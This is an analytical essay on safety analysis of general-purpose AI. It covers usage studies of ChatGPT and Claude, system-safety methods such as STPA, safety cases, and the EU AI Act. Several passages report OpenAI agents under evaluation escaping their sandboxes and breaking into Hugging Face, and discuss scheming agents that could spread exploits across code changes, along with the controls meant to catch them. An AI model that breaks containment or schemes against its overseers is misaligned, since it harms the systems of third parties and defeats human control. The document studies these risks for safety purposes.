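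The largest study of ChatGPT is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard. The team sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. After a program removed personal details, a language model classified each message into one of 24 categories, using the ten messages before it as context. The team grouped these categories into seven topics. Nobody on the team read the messages. They checked the classifier by comparing its labels with human judgements on a public collection of chatbot conversations.

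Five of the seven topics accounted for about nine tenths of messages:

| Topic | Examples | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | Tutoring, how-to advice, health and fitness | about 29% | about 29% |
| Writing | Editing, e-mails, translation, fiction | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | Facts, products, recipes | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | Programming, calculation, data analysis | 12% | about 5% |
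| Multimedia | Making or analysing images | 2% | just over 7% |

The rest were self-expression, such as greetings and personal reflection, and messages that were unclear or fitted nowhere else.

Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of all messages between June 2024 and June 2025, while total daily messages rose from 451 million to 2,627 million. Most of the shift away from work came from existing users changing what they did, rather than from new kinds of people signing up. Chatterji and colleagues think use grew partly because the models improved and partly because users were "slowly discovering new uses for existing capabilities".

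The second reason matters to an organisation that freezes its model to keep an analysis valid, because people can still put a frozen model to new uses. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also reports that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time. According to TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on an OpenAI post, users who signed up six months ago send about 50% more messages a day than they did at first and do nearly twice as many kinds of work.

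The Economic Index is Anthropic's series of reports on its Claude models. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) matched conversations from one week in February to tasks in O*NET, a US government-backed catalogue of what people do in each occupation. On the Claude website, the ten most common tasks made up 19% of conversations, down from 24% three months earlier. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Traffic from developers who build Claude into their own software became more concentrated, with the share of the top ten tasks rising from 28% in August 2025 to 33%.

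Claude's users also differ from ChatGPT's. Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 35% of conversations on the Claude website, while programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. The categories don't match exactly, but the gap is wide enough that an analyst should not use one company's records to model another company's users.

The newest edition, from June, sorts conversations by what Claude produced. Anthropic (2026) used more than 30 types of output and found at least one of them in 93% of conversations. Explanations were the most common (17%), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Anthropic also began sampling continuously, whereas each earlier edition had covered seven days. Personal use rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people used Claude less for business letters and slides and more for emotional support, medical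 questions and investment advice. On the day before the US tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A company that tested its assistant on a week of office traffic in May would have seen little of this variation.

### The case for modelling the common uses

These records make the public assistant look easier to model than it did in theory. Writing, practical guidance and seeking information cover about 77% of ChatGPT conversations. When Chatterji and colleagues matched messages to O*NET's 41 general work activities, seven activities covered 76.9%, and the most common ones were much the same for managers, engineers and sales staff. Anthropic found that almost every work task in its February sample had already appeared in an earlier sample. A list of 41 activities is short enough for a domain model, and it gives the analyst a stopping point at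 the level of functions, where there was otherwise none.

However, the most common activity on the list is "Getting Information", with 19.3% of messages. That category excludes about as little as "answering questions" did. Broad enough categories will cover nearly everything, so high coverage alone is little evidence that an analyst could derive limits from them.

A fixed list also makes novelty hard to see. A classifier limited to O*NET's tasks will put a new kind of use under the nearest existing one, so the lack of new tasks in February is fairly weak evidence that people had stopped finding new uses. In the same three months, automated sales outreach and automated trading, in which Claude monitored markets and proposed investments, each at least doubled its share of developer traffic. Neither is hard to describe, but an analyst who had ranked uses by their share in November could easily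 have given them too little attention.

The type of output doesn't show how closely anyone supervised the work. In Claude's chat products, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt. With only one prompt, the user may see nothing until the work is finished.

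### What the classification hides

OpenAI adapted its 24 categories from a tool that its research teams use to see which capabilities people request. One category is "Health, Fitness, Beauty, or Self-Care", so questions about face cream count as the same use as questions about chest pain. That grouping is reasonable for product planning, but a safety analyst would want to separate the two.

Outside researchers have studied what such categories contain by asking users for their data. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for *How People Use ChatGPT*, a different study with the same main title. They applied OpenAI's categories, then used a program to group the conversations by similarity without a preset list of topics. Health was the largest group in India (8.0%) and Brazil (9.2%), and translation between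 Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan (7.2%). Religious questions were prominent in Nigeria and Pakistan. In Brazil, 5.5% of conversations were about self-reflection and emotions.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited through a website for paid online piecework, so these shares don't describe whole countries. But they show that one product can have different main purposes in different places. OpenAI's standard categories would partly hide this difference. Even with groups made to fit the data, between 5% and 9% of conversations in each country belonged to none of them.

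Classifiers make mistakes too. One of the researchers labelled 194 conversations without seeing the program's labels. The researcher and the program agreed 88% of the time on whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal use. They agreed much less on whether the user was asking for something, having a task done or expressing feelings. The researcher agreed with only 35% of the program's "expressive" labels. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella defined this label a little differently from OpenAI, so the error rate may not apply to OpenAI's figures.

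The mistakes are informative because most expressive conversations are mixed. One author read 100 of them from each country and found that nearly all also contained a request. In one, a user described symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. A designer or a program would have trouble classifying this conversation under a rule that permits medical information but excludes emotional support.

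Privacy rules also remove data that a safety analyst would look for. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations and banned accounts. They also merged any work activity with fewer than 100 users into a "suppressed" group. These protections are sensible, but children are among the users most likely to need special limits, and some banned accounts presumably belonged to people trying to do harm. The study covers only consumer plans. In *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), OpenAI still leaves out its business and education products and its coding agent, and acknowledges that the figures therefore understate use at work and in education.

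Shares of messages can also make a common use look rare. Only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection, but in a survey for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 26.7% of respondents had used ChatGPT for mental health support and 47.0% for advice on health and wellness. The survey covered somewhat different topics and relied on self-reports, but the figures are compatible. Someone who asks for recipes every day and for emotional support once a month would count in the survey even though very few of their messages are about emotional support.

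Anthropic writes in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that analyses by AI developers often answer the developer's own questions, while public collections of conversations lean towards casual use. The company let three outside research groups design studies of Claude's users but still ran the data collection itself. An analyst who wants to know how often people ask about chest pain needs either this kind of access or users willing to donate their records.

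### The size of the remainder

People sent 2.627 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025. Even if a domain model's categories covered 99.9% of them, about 2.6 million messages a day, or 30 every second, would fall outside the model.

The daily number of messages is probably higher now. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports more than 1 billion active users for July 2026. If each user sends as many messages as in 2025, the daily total is now about 3.75 billion. This estimate is rough because OpenAI may count active users differently now, and people tend to send more messages the longer they have an account.

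| Share of messages inside the model | Messages outside it per day, June 2025 | Messages outside it per day, 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 131 million | 188 million |
| 99% | 26 million | 38 million |
| 99.9% | 2.6 million | 3.8 million |
| 99.99% | 260,000 | 380,000 |

The 99.9% figure is an assumption, and it is generous because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's groups left out so many conversations. A study of the present size could not confirm it. A use that accounts for one message in a million would appear about once in OpenAI's sample of 1.1 million messages, and nobody could distinguish it from a classification error. The same use would occur about 2,600 times a day at the June 2025 volume.

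Most of the 2.6 million messages outside the model would be harmless, and limits on the assistant's tools would still apply to them. The remainder is a problem for limits that depend on knowing the user's purpose, such as how much to say about the dose of a drug. Analysts could write specific limits of this kind for common uses and a cautious default for everything else. This would work only if the system can recognize unfamiliar requests, and classifiers' trouble with mixed conversations suggests that it will sometimes make mistakes.

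Analysts also can't rank uses by frequency alone. People ask for translation far more often than for help in a crisis, but a mistake in responding to a crisis can be fatal. Because use is concentrated, it makes sense to model the common uses first, but the rarer ones still need to be modeled.

### Purposes that users bring

MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) summarises seven lawsuits over harm that the plaintiffs attribute to OpenAI's chatbot. The Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed the suits in November 2025 on behalf of teenagers and adults. The claims include wrongful death and assisted suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear.

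By June 2026, a coalition of US state attorneys general was also investigating OpenAI and had asked it for information on a wide range of topics. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports a spokesperson's reply that OpenAI was cooperating, took their concerns seriously and worked every day to bring AI's benefits to people safely. Uko, a journalist at Tom's Hardware, notes that the investigation is a way of gathering information, not a finding of wrongdoing. Uko also points out that chatbots can invite people to disclose medical concerns and emotional distress during ordinary use.

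The plaintiffs' claims are allegations, and the courts must decide whether ChatGPT caused the harm and whether OpenAI was at fault. But the donated conversations and the survey already establish that people use ChatGPT for medical advice and emotional support.

These uses do less for the objection than they might seem to. The objection is that nobody can know the purposes of general-purpose AI in time to design for them, but medical advice and emotional support are ordinary purposes with familiar names. OpenAI's 24 categories include one for health and one for relationships and personal reflection. By 2025, then, an analyst working on the next version of ChatGPT could have entered both at the top of the hierarchy and asked what each requires, such as a way to reach a human in an emergency. (How far the law holds a provider responsible for foreseeable misuse is a separate question.)

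The objection is stronger for a first release. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it had no records of public use, so its analysts would have had to guess how people would use it. Once a product has users, analysts can begin the design-stage analysis of each new version with the records of the last one. Those records are less useful for predicting purposes that only a new ability makes possible. Image-related messages jumped in April 2025 after ChatGPT gained new image-generation features, and earlier usage would not have shown how many people wanted them.

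An analyst who lists "emotional support" as a purpose still has to set limits by deciding whether the assistant should provide it, refuse it or refer the user elsewhere, and at what point in a conversation that began as homework. A provider's criteria for success and safety may also conflict. Measuring success by how much people use the product or like its answers can favour agreeing with a distressed user when safety requires disagreement. An abstraction hierarchy would put both criteria at the level of values, where a designer could see the conflict before release.

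### Agents outside their setting

In the most serious recent incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No member of the public had given the agents a new purpose. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the incident. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that about 1,200 agents were working in separate sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments. The sandboxes should have separated the agents from one another and from other companies' systems, but they failed.

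Responsibility is also disputed here. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, a coalition of 15 states alleges that the model operated without adequate safeguards or oversight.

The deployment was strikingly narrow. OpenAI had chosen the task, the tools and the surroundings, and the agents had no casual users. A work domain model of one sandbox could have described its purpose precisely and still left out the other agents and Hugging Face, because the analyst would have treated the sandbox's boundary as the domain's boundary. Naikar and colleagues' rule is that things which strongly affect each other belong inside the same boundary. Applying it would have put all the agents in one model, but only if the analyst had first considered that they might be able to affect each other.

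McLean and colleagues' broken-links method, which they used on an imagined road system, would not have prompted this thought, because it starts from links that the designers intended, and these agents communicated where the designers had intended none. An analyst would also need to take pairs of things that are meant to be separate and suppose that they become connected. 1,200 agents form more than 700,000 such pairs, but a domain model works with categories, so it would need only two entries, "agent to agent" and "agent to outside system".

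## Arguments for analysing the deployment instead of the model

The usual reply to the objection is that analysts can study general-purpose AI one deployment at a time. The Hugging Face break-in seems to count against this reply because it began in a narrow deployment. But many who defend the reply come from system safety, a branch of safety engineering that counts much more than the software as part of the system. By their standards, an analysis of a deployment that includes a sandbox must also cover the network, the other agents and the supervising staff.

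### Safety as a property of a system

Roel Dobbe, who studies system safety at Delft University of Technology, wrote *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* in February 2025 in response to the first *International AI Safety Report*. That report's glossary defines a system as one or more AI models plus components such as a user interface or content filters. Dobbe objects that this definition leaves out people. An analyst who stops at the interface will look for remedies in the software and tend to miss staff training, working procedures and bans on particular uses.

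Dobbe also thinks that AI researchers confuse safety with reliability. A reliable model rarely produces bad output, and engineers can measure that by testing the model alone. Safety depends on what happens to the output afterwards. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, Dobbe argues that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A very accurate face recognition system is dangerous if someone uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but pilots can still fly safely because they get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

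The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a similar argument in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*. They compared building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. The text of a polite e-mail asking someone to open an attachment doesn't show whether it is routine office work or the start of a fraud.

Dobbe worries about Leveson's "curse of flexibility", particularly in general-purpose AI. The strength of steel limits what a bridge engineer can build. Software has no such physical limits, so its makers keep adding functions and often patch failures with more software instead of revisiting the design. The only limit left is how much people can understand. Leveson thinks the worst problems arise when no one knows what a program is supposed to do, or what it must never do. Facts like the strength of steel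 fill the lower levels of the hierarchy in a work domain model, and engineers have few such facts to enter for a large neural network.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron because nobody can state safety goals without a context, and a general-purpose model has no particular one. For many safety-critical settings, Dobbe advises against general-purpose AI and recommends simpler models that engineers can design a system around.

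The conclusion goes further than the argument supports. If safety belongs only to systems in a setting, a model by itself is neither safe nor unsafe, and it may still be a good part of a safe system. The weather forecasts, for example, are unreliable, but the rest of the system makes up for it. Dobbe does show that a developer cannot certify a model as safe for every use. But how well a hospital can guard against errors from a part it does not understand presumably depends on the job. A nurse has time to catch a wrong word in a discharge letter, but may have none to catch a wrong dose from an automatic pump.

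### A part with every possible use

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes downstream from upstream analysis. In downstream analysis, which is traditional in safety engineering, engineers assess a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that setting is a stated set of road layouts, speed limits and weather conditions, called the operational design domain. In upstream analysis, which is typical of work on the most advanced AI models, researchers look for dangers that don't depend on any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

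The case for analysing the deployment is easy to see with hardware. McDermid and colleagues consider the same robot in a care home and in a factory. A factory can train everyone who comes near the robot, or put a fence around it. Care home residents may be frail or confused, and a robot that must stay away from them is little use. A push that a factory worker would hardly notice could break a resident's hip, so a force limit that suits the factory may be far too high for the care home.

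Manufacturers sometimes have to analyse a part before they know where it will be used. The car industry calls such a part a safety element out of context, and McDermid and colleagues use an electric motor to explain why analysing one is harder than analysing a single finished design. Suppose a motor can fail in four ways: it can stop, run too fast, run backwards or overheat. The harm from each failure depends on the machine, since a stopped motor is a nuisance in a desk fan but an emergency in a hospital ventilator. The designer of one machine therefore has four cases to consider, while a supplier whose motor goes into 500 kinds of machine has 2,000 and has never seen most of the machines.

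Suppliers deal with this by stating, as assumptions, the conditions under which the part is safe. They analyse it for those conditions only and leave the customer to check that the conditions hold. Safety engineers can therefore handle parts with many uses without listing the uses, provided the supplier knows what the part can do. A motor's maker can state its top speed, and customers will not discover later that the motor can do an entirely different kind of work.

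Engineers usually present the results of such work in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They write that traditional safety cases rely on clear boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and that generative AI is the opposite. But they also argue that prompts, tools and working procedures shape a model's behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess its safety apart from the surrounding system. An analyst who studied the model alone would therefore face the same unpredictability with less information.

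### Hazard analyses of real AI systems

Human factors researchers who studied general AI had to invent systems to analyse, such as MILTON. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) instead analysed three kinds of system that exist or are in development: a Dutch tool that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian algorithm that sets insulin doses without a person in the loop, and a type of website where artists turn text into images, for example to make storyboards for videos.

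They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis that Leveson helped to develop. For the sepsis tool, it goes roughly like this:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as the death of a baby, and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw a boundary around the parts that somebody can control.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what feedback comes back. The doctor orders blood tests, partly on the basis of the alert.
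3. They take each control action and ask when it would be unsafe. The doctor might order the test too late.
4. They work out how this could happen, for instance because the doctor misunderstands the alert, and write requirements to prevent it.

Auditors who examine only the model could judge its accuracy acceptable and still miss the hazard that arises when a doctor misreads or overtrusts an imperfect alert. The tool's role also depends on hospital policy. The alert is advice if doctors may ignore it, but the same software in effect controls doctors if the hospital requires them to act on the alert.

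The image websites are the closest of the three to a public assistant, because people can use them for almost any picture. Rismani and colleagues found that a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they redrew it around making and publishing one kind of output, such as a storyboard. Within that boundary, people can change the prompt, the safety filters and the decision to publish. A boundary around the model alone was of limited use, because the people they consulted had little insight into or control over what the models had learned. Narrowing the scope worked here, but using the same website to fake a photograph for an insurance claim needs a separate analysis.

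The team also kept finding a kind of scenario that STPA does not usually cover, in which retraining, updates or wider use make the existing safeguards inadequate. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a rule from a similar hazard. Under this rule, safeguards must match the deployed model's abilities at all times, and the system must detect any shortfall and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. An analyst can write this rule at the design stage without knowing which abilities will appear, but following it is harder because someone has to notice a new ability before it causes harm.

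Rismani and colleagues show that analysts can apply STPA to AI systems, though none of the systems they studied was an agent. They provide much less evidence that STPA finds the hazards that matter most, because the lead author did most of the analysis. The team also checked the results against experts and published research, not against later failures.

### RobotCorp

An exercise by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, comes closer to the hard case of a general-purpose agent in a safety-critical business. They invented RobotCorp, a company that makes robots that work alongside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. The safety team must keep the risk of injury very low and losses from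 the agent's code below $10 million. It has to consider both mistakes and scheming, in which an AI secretly works against the people it is supposed to serve.

Four people played the roles of safety experts and decision-makers over 12 weeks. They began with a safety case that Google DeepMind had published, which argued that its model was not capable of causing severe harm by scheming. It was of little use to a customer, for several reasons:

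- It covered use inside Google, under Google's own oversight. RobotCorp would get the model without the oversight.
- Barrett and colleagues took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, which is 100 times RobotCorp's limit.
- DeepMind's researchers and outside reviewers had raised doubts about the argument that nobody had resolved.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) also found it unclear whether "the AI model" in the safety case meant the language model alone or the model with its tools, memory and guardrails. The safety case was nominally about a model, but its argument depended on the deployment, and its readers did not have a full description of that deployment.

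The RobotCorp team could not make a case for general use of Gemini across the company. They narrowed the use to writing code for the product development team. They also widened the system, to include the software development process, the way the company learns from mistakes and the robots' surroundings. The wider system had room for controls that the agent itself did not provide:

- Every change the agent proposes goes through checks before it can enter the product, on computers the agent cannot reach.
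- The checking tools should have different blind spots. They examine the agent's changes together as well as singly, in case it has spread an exploit over several.
- If the model version, the agent software or the permissions change, the agent loses the right to merge code until the company has repeated the evaluation.
- If harmful code still gets through, physical controls on the robots should prevent injury.

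None of these controls requires a complete list of what Gemini can do. RobotCorp takes responsibility for the agent as configured and leaves the base model outside the boundary.

According to Barrett and colleagues, these changes made an "unmakeable" case feasible. But the team also lowered the bar considerably by changing the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep investing in controls and evidence, so that the company could decide about deployment later. The company is fictional, and nobody has gathered the evidence that the controls would work. It is also unclear whether all the controls on the agent's code could fail for the same reason.

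### Hazards that travel with the model

Relins and Birks (2026), who study policing, argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that a deployment shouldn't be treated as narrow just because its job is narrow. They want the rules to follow "the model, not the wrapper", because a general-purpose model carries certain properties into every product built on it, including learned bias and a tendency to give convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answer.

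Bias is a good example. Relins and Birks cite research in which models passed direct tests for bias, but indirect tests showed that they still associated race with crime and weapons, and these associations affected decisions. If a police force uses such a model to summarise incidents, the summaries might describe one ethnic group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed". Each summary could be defensible by itself, so an officer who reads them one at a time is unlikely to spot the pattern.

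The bias is present wherever the model is used, but the harm it does depends on the task. Suppose the force uses the same model only to copy dates and vehicle registrations from statements into a database. Every field then has a right answer, so staff can measure accuracy by checking a sample. Relins and Birks would still class this tool as general-purpose AI, and they are right that its errors would pass to anyone who uses the database. But their argument that nobody can measure accuracy is about open-ended output, which a deployer can choose to avoid.

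A tool's purpose can change after deployment while the tool stays the same, perhaps without anyone deciding that it should. Incident summaries, for example, may start as an administrative convenience and later reach a supervisor who is deciding whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. A deployer can write down a purpose on the first day, which the provider of a public assistant cannot really do. The deployer then has to keep checking that staff still use the tool for that purpose.

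Some hazards are easier to deal with in the model than in each deployment. If a model can explain how to make a bomb, the developer could train it once to refuse such questions, instead of thousands of shops each blocking them in their customer-service chatbots. Cullen (2024) argued along these lines in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, saying that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either entirely.

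### One flaw in many deployments

Suppose 100 companies use the same model, and each correctly calculates that its deployment has a 1% chance of a serious failure this year. On average, one deployment will fail. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in ten million. If the only cause is a flaw in the model that affects everyone, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail together. Each company's risk is 1% in both cases, so even careful separate analyses would not reveal the difference.

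Safety engineers call this common-mode failure. Researchers call the underlying condition, in which many decision-makers rely on one system, algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, noisier judgements would.

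Buying models from different developers protects less against shared errors than one might hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some of the answers may have leaked into the training data, so the exact figures are uncertain.

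Programs written by different models also tend to fail on the same tests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of 12 models and 224 problems, in which a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs' errors were independent. For example, if each program is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five would be wrong about 0.9% of the time. With less than half of that improvement, it would be wrong more than 5% of the time.

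This matters for RobotCorp, whose checks depend on tools with different blind spots. If those tools are also language models, their blind spots probably overlap with the agent's. A mechanical limit on a robot's speed doesn't share those blind spots, so a deployer can protect itself to some extent with safeguards that contain no AI. The deployer still can't see how many other organisations depend on the same model. The provider can see more of this, and a regulator could ask the provider for that information.

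### Deployments that affect each other

Deployments can also cause trouble together even when none is faulty. For example, many firms' purchasing agents might all read the same report that a component may run short. Each agent could place a sensible order within its limits, and together the orders could cause the shortage. Each firm's analysts would have treated the other firms' agents as part of the environment. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites research reporting that similar agents can react together to the same information, spread shared errors through a network and supervise each other poorly.

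In principle, work domain analysis could address this by drawing the boundary around the whole market, much as the frigate's analysts extended their model to the task group. But nobody commands all the purchasing agents the way a navy commands a task group, so an analyst might find the right limit and have no one to enforce it. A single firm can still limit its own agents, for example by requiring a person to approve any unusually large order.

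### Whether deployers can do the work

Analysing every deployment takes people and money. Relins and Birks point out that building narrow AI required developers to do much of the safety work along the way. To build a program that predicts reoffending, a team has to define the task, inspect the data and measure the errors. A police force with a general-purpose model can start a new use by writing a prompt, without having to do any of this. New uses can therefore appear much faster than anyone can analyse them.

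They don't think the usual safeguards make up for this. Expert evaluators have no agreed methods for judging a general-purpose model's output in police work. An officer who reviews a long summary has to read the original documents to find out what it omitted, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

The RobotCorp exercise supports them on the effort required, because 12 weeks of work on one imaginary deployment did not get as far as testing the controls. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes STPA's cost, not its value, as the main constraint on its use, and proposes an AI tool to do part of the work. But when the researchers ran STPA on the tool, they found new hazards, such as the tool e-mailing a report with unresolved validation errors.

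Relins and Birks, like Dobbe, prefer narrow tools where these are available, but accept that often none will be. They want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is evidence about how it behaves in particular police tasks. An independent body would produce this evidence and could authorise or suspend uses.

This proposal supports scoping more than their remark about the wrapper suggests, because evidence about a particular police task is evidence about a kind of deployment. Their complaint is largely that individual forces cannot produce this evidence alone. A central body could study incident summaries once on behalf of all forces, but each force would still have to find out who reads its summaries and what those readers decide based on them.

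### What a model's developer could supply

Most of these objections are reasons to share the work, not to stop analysing deployments. McDermid and colleagues discuss modular safety cases, which would allow a developer to argue for the safety of the model under stated conditions, and a deployer to argue for the safety of its use. Barrett and colleagues ask AI developers to supply component safety cases of this kind, as suppliers in other safety-critical industries do:

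| What the developer would supply | What a customer like RobotCorp could do with it |
|---|---|
| The conditions under which the safety claim holds, and what it requires of the customer | Check that its own oversight meets them |
| Known ways the model can fail, and known routes for attacks or scheming | List hazards without having to work them out from the model's behaviour |
| Results of capability tests, tied to one exact configuration | Decide how strong its controls must be, and know when an update has made the results out of date |

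This would deal fairly well with hazards that come from the model itself, provided the developer has found them. It would help less with interactions between deployments, which neither the developer nor any one customer controls.

A component case would be most useful if it held in every deployment, whatever oversight the customer had. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can keep making such a case by arguing that their models lack the ability to cause harm, given the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents displayed in the Hugging Face break-in. A developer could argue instead that its model is aligned and so would not cause harm even if it could, but Barrett and colleagues know of no safety case that does this. For now, RobotCorp and every other customer with a similar plan would have to design their own controls and prove that they work.

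## Scoped deployments in law and in regulated trials

The law already makes some companies analyse AI one use at a time. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, and American medical device law both start from a written statement of what a product is for. Under these laws, the company that sells the product largely chooses the boundary of the analysis, whereas in a work domain analysis the analysts choose it. The company's choice determines which risks it must examine.

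### Intended purpose in the AI Act

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A system's intended purpose is the use the provider means it for, including the context and conditions. Sales material, instructions and technical documentation all count as evidence of that purpose. A provider that advertises a chatbot to doctors therefore can't easily rely on a line in the manual saying it is not for medical use.

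The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that filters job applications or serves as a safety component in a machine. Their providers must study the risks of the intended purpose and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

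A provider therefore can't narrow its analysis just by writing down a narrow purpose. Usage records also widen what counts as foreseeable, since a company whose own records show people asking for medical advice would struggle to call that use unforeseeable. The definition's reference to other AI systems would have been a useful prompt for anyone analysing the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, although the Act exempts much pre-market testing. The definition does little about misuse that depends on undiscovered abilities, because such misuse is hard to call foreseeable.

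A provider can try to keep a public assistant out of the high-risk class by not offering it for any of the purposes on the Act's list. If an employer then used the assistant to rank job applicants, the employer would take over the legal role of provider, because that role passes to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, even if the system is a general-purpose one. The employer would then have to manage the risks, write the technical documentation and arrange for human oversight.

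The original provider must normally help by handing over information, but it is exempt if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a ban takes on the provider's duties without much of the provider's knowledge. This leaves the safety analysis to the party least able to do it, though it may be fair to the employer. The rule also depends on somebody noticing the change of purpose, and a manager who starts pasting CVs into a chat window may not realise that doing so has legal consequences.

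None of these high-risk duties applies yet, so there is no record of how well analyses under these rules predict harm. According to the law firm Cooley, a regulation amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside other products. These are delays of 16 and 12 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, which adds that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. The European Commission is still working out which systems are high-risk, and the law firm Paul, Weiss describes new draft guidelines on the question.

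### What a model's developer must pass on

The Act separately defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can become part of many systems. The definition doesn't mention intended purpose, so legislators had to create other duties for the developers of these models. Those duties began to apply in August 2025.

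One duty, similar to a supplier's duty to describe a motor, requires developers to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. The minimum includes the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and some information about the training data.

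This is less than a customer like the fictional RobotCorp would need. The minimum list does not include test results, known ways the model can fail or known routes for attacks. Developers of the most capable models must document their evaluations and adversarial testing for the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, but deployers have no general right to see everything the regulator can. Many developers publish test results anyway, and a deployer can use them to partly fill in the level of the abstraction hierarchy that records what objects can do.

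A company that trains someone else's model further may become the legal provider of a new model. Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest this happens when the further training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Few companies will reach that threshold, because further training typically used less in the cases that Davidson et al. and Epoch AI studied. A company can therefore change what a model can do without taking on a model developer's duties, although it may still be responsible for the system it builds with the model.

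### Risk scenarios without a fixed use

For the most capable models, the Act requires developers to assess "systemic" risks, which are large-scale harms that could spread through the many products built on a model. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to carry out the assessment:

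1. The developer starts with four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also looks for others.
2. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the model could lead to harm.
3. It tests the model and combines the results with outside information, such as research on similar models, to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
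4. It compares the estimate with levels of risk that it defined beforehand, and leaves a safety margin.

A scenario might describe an amateur who uses the model to plan, obtain and prepare a toxin. It specifies a person, an ability and a route to harm, but no product. Like the hazard analysis method STPA, the analysis starts from losses to avoid, so the developer can do it without knowing what customers will use the model for.

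This approach suits harms so serious that hardly any purpose could justify them, but it is much less useful for limits that depend on the user's purpose, such as what an assistant should say about drug doses. Poor advice to one person will often fall outside both the high-risk list and the four systemic risks. Consumer and liability law may still apply, but mostly after someone has been harmed. The public assistant's most common uses therefore get less design-stage analysis under the Act than a hiring tool or a bioweapon scenario.

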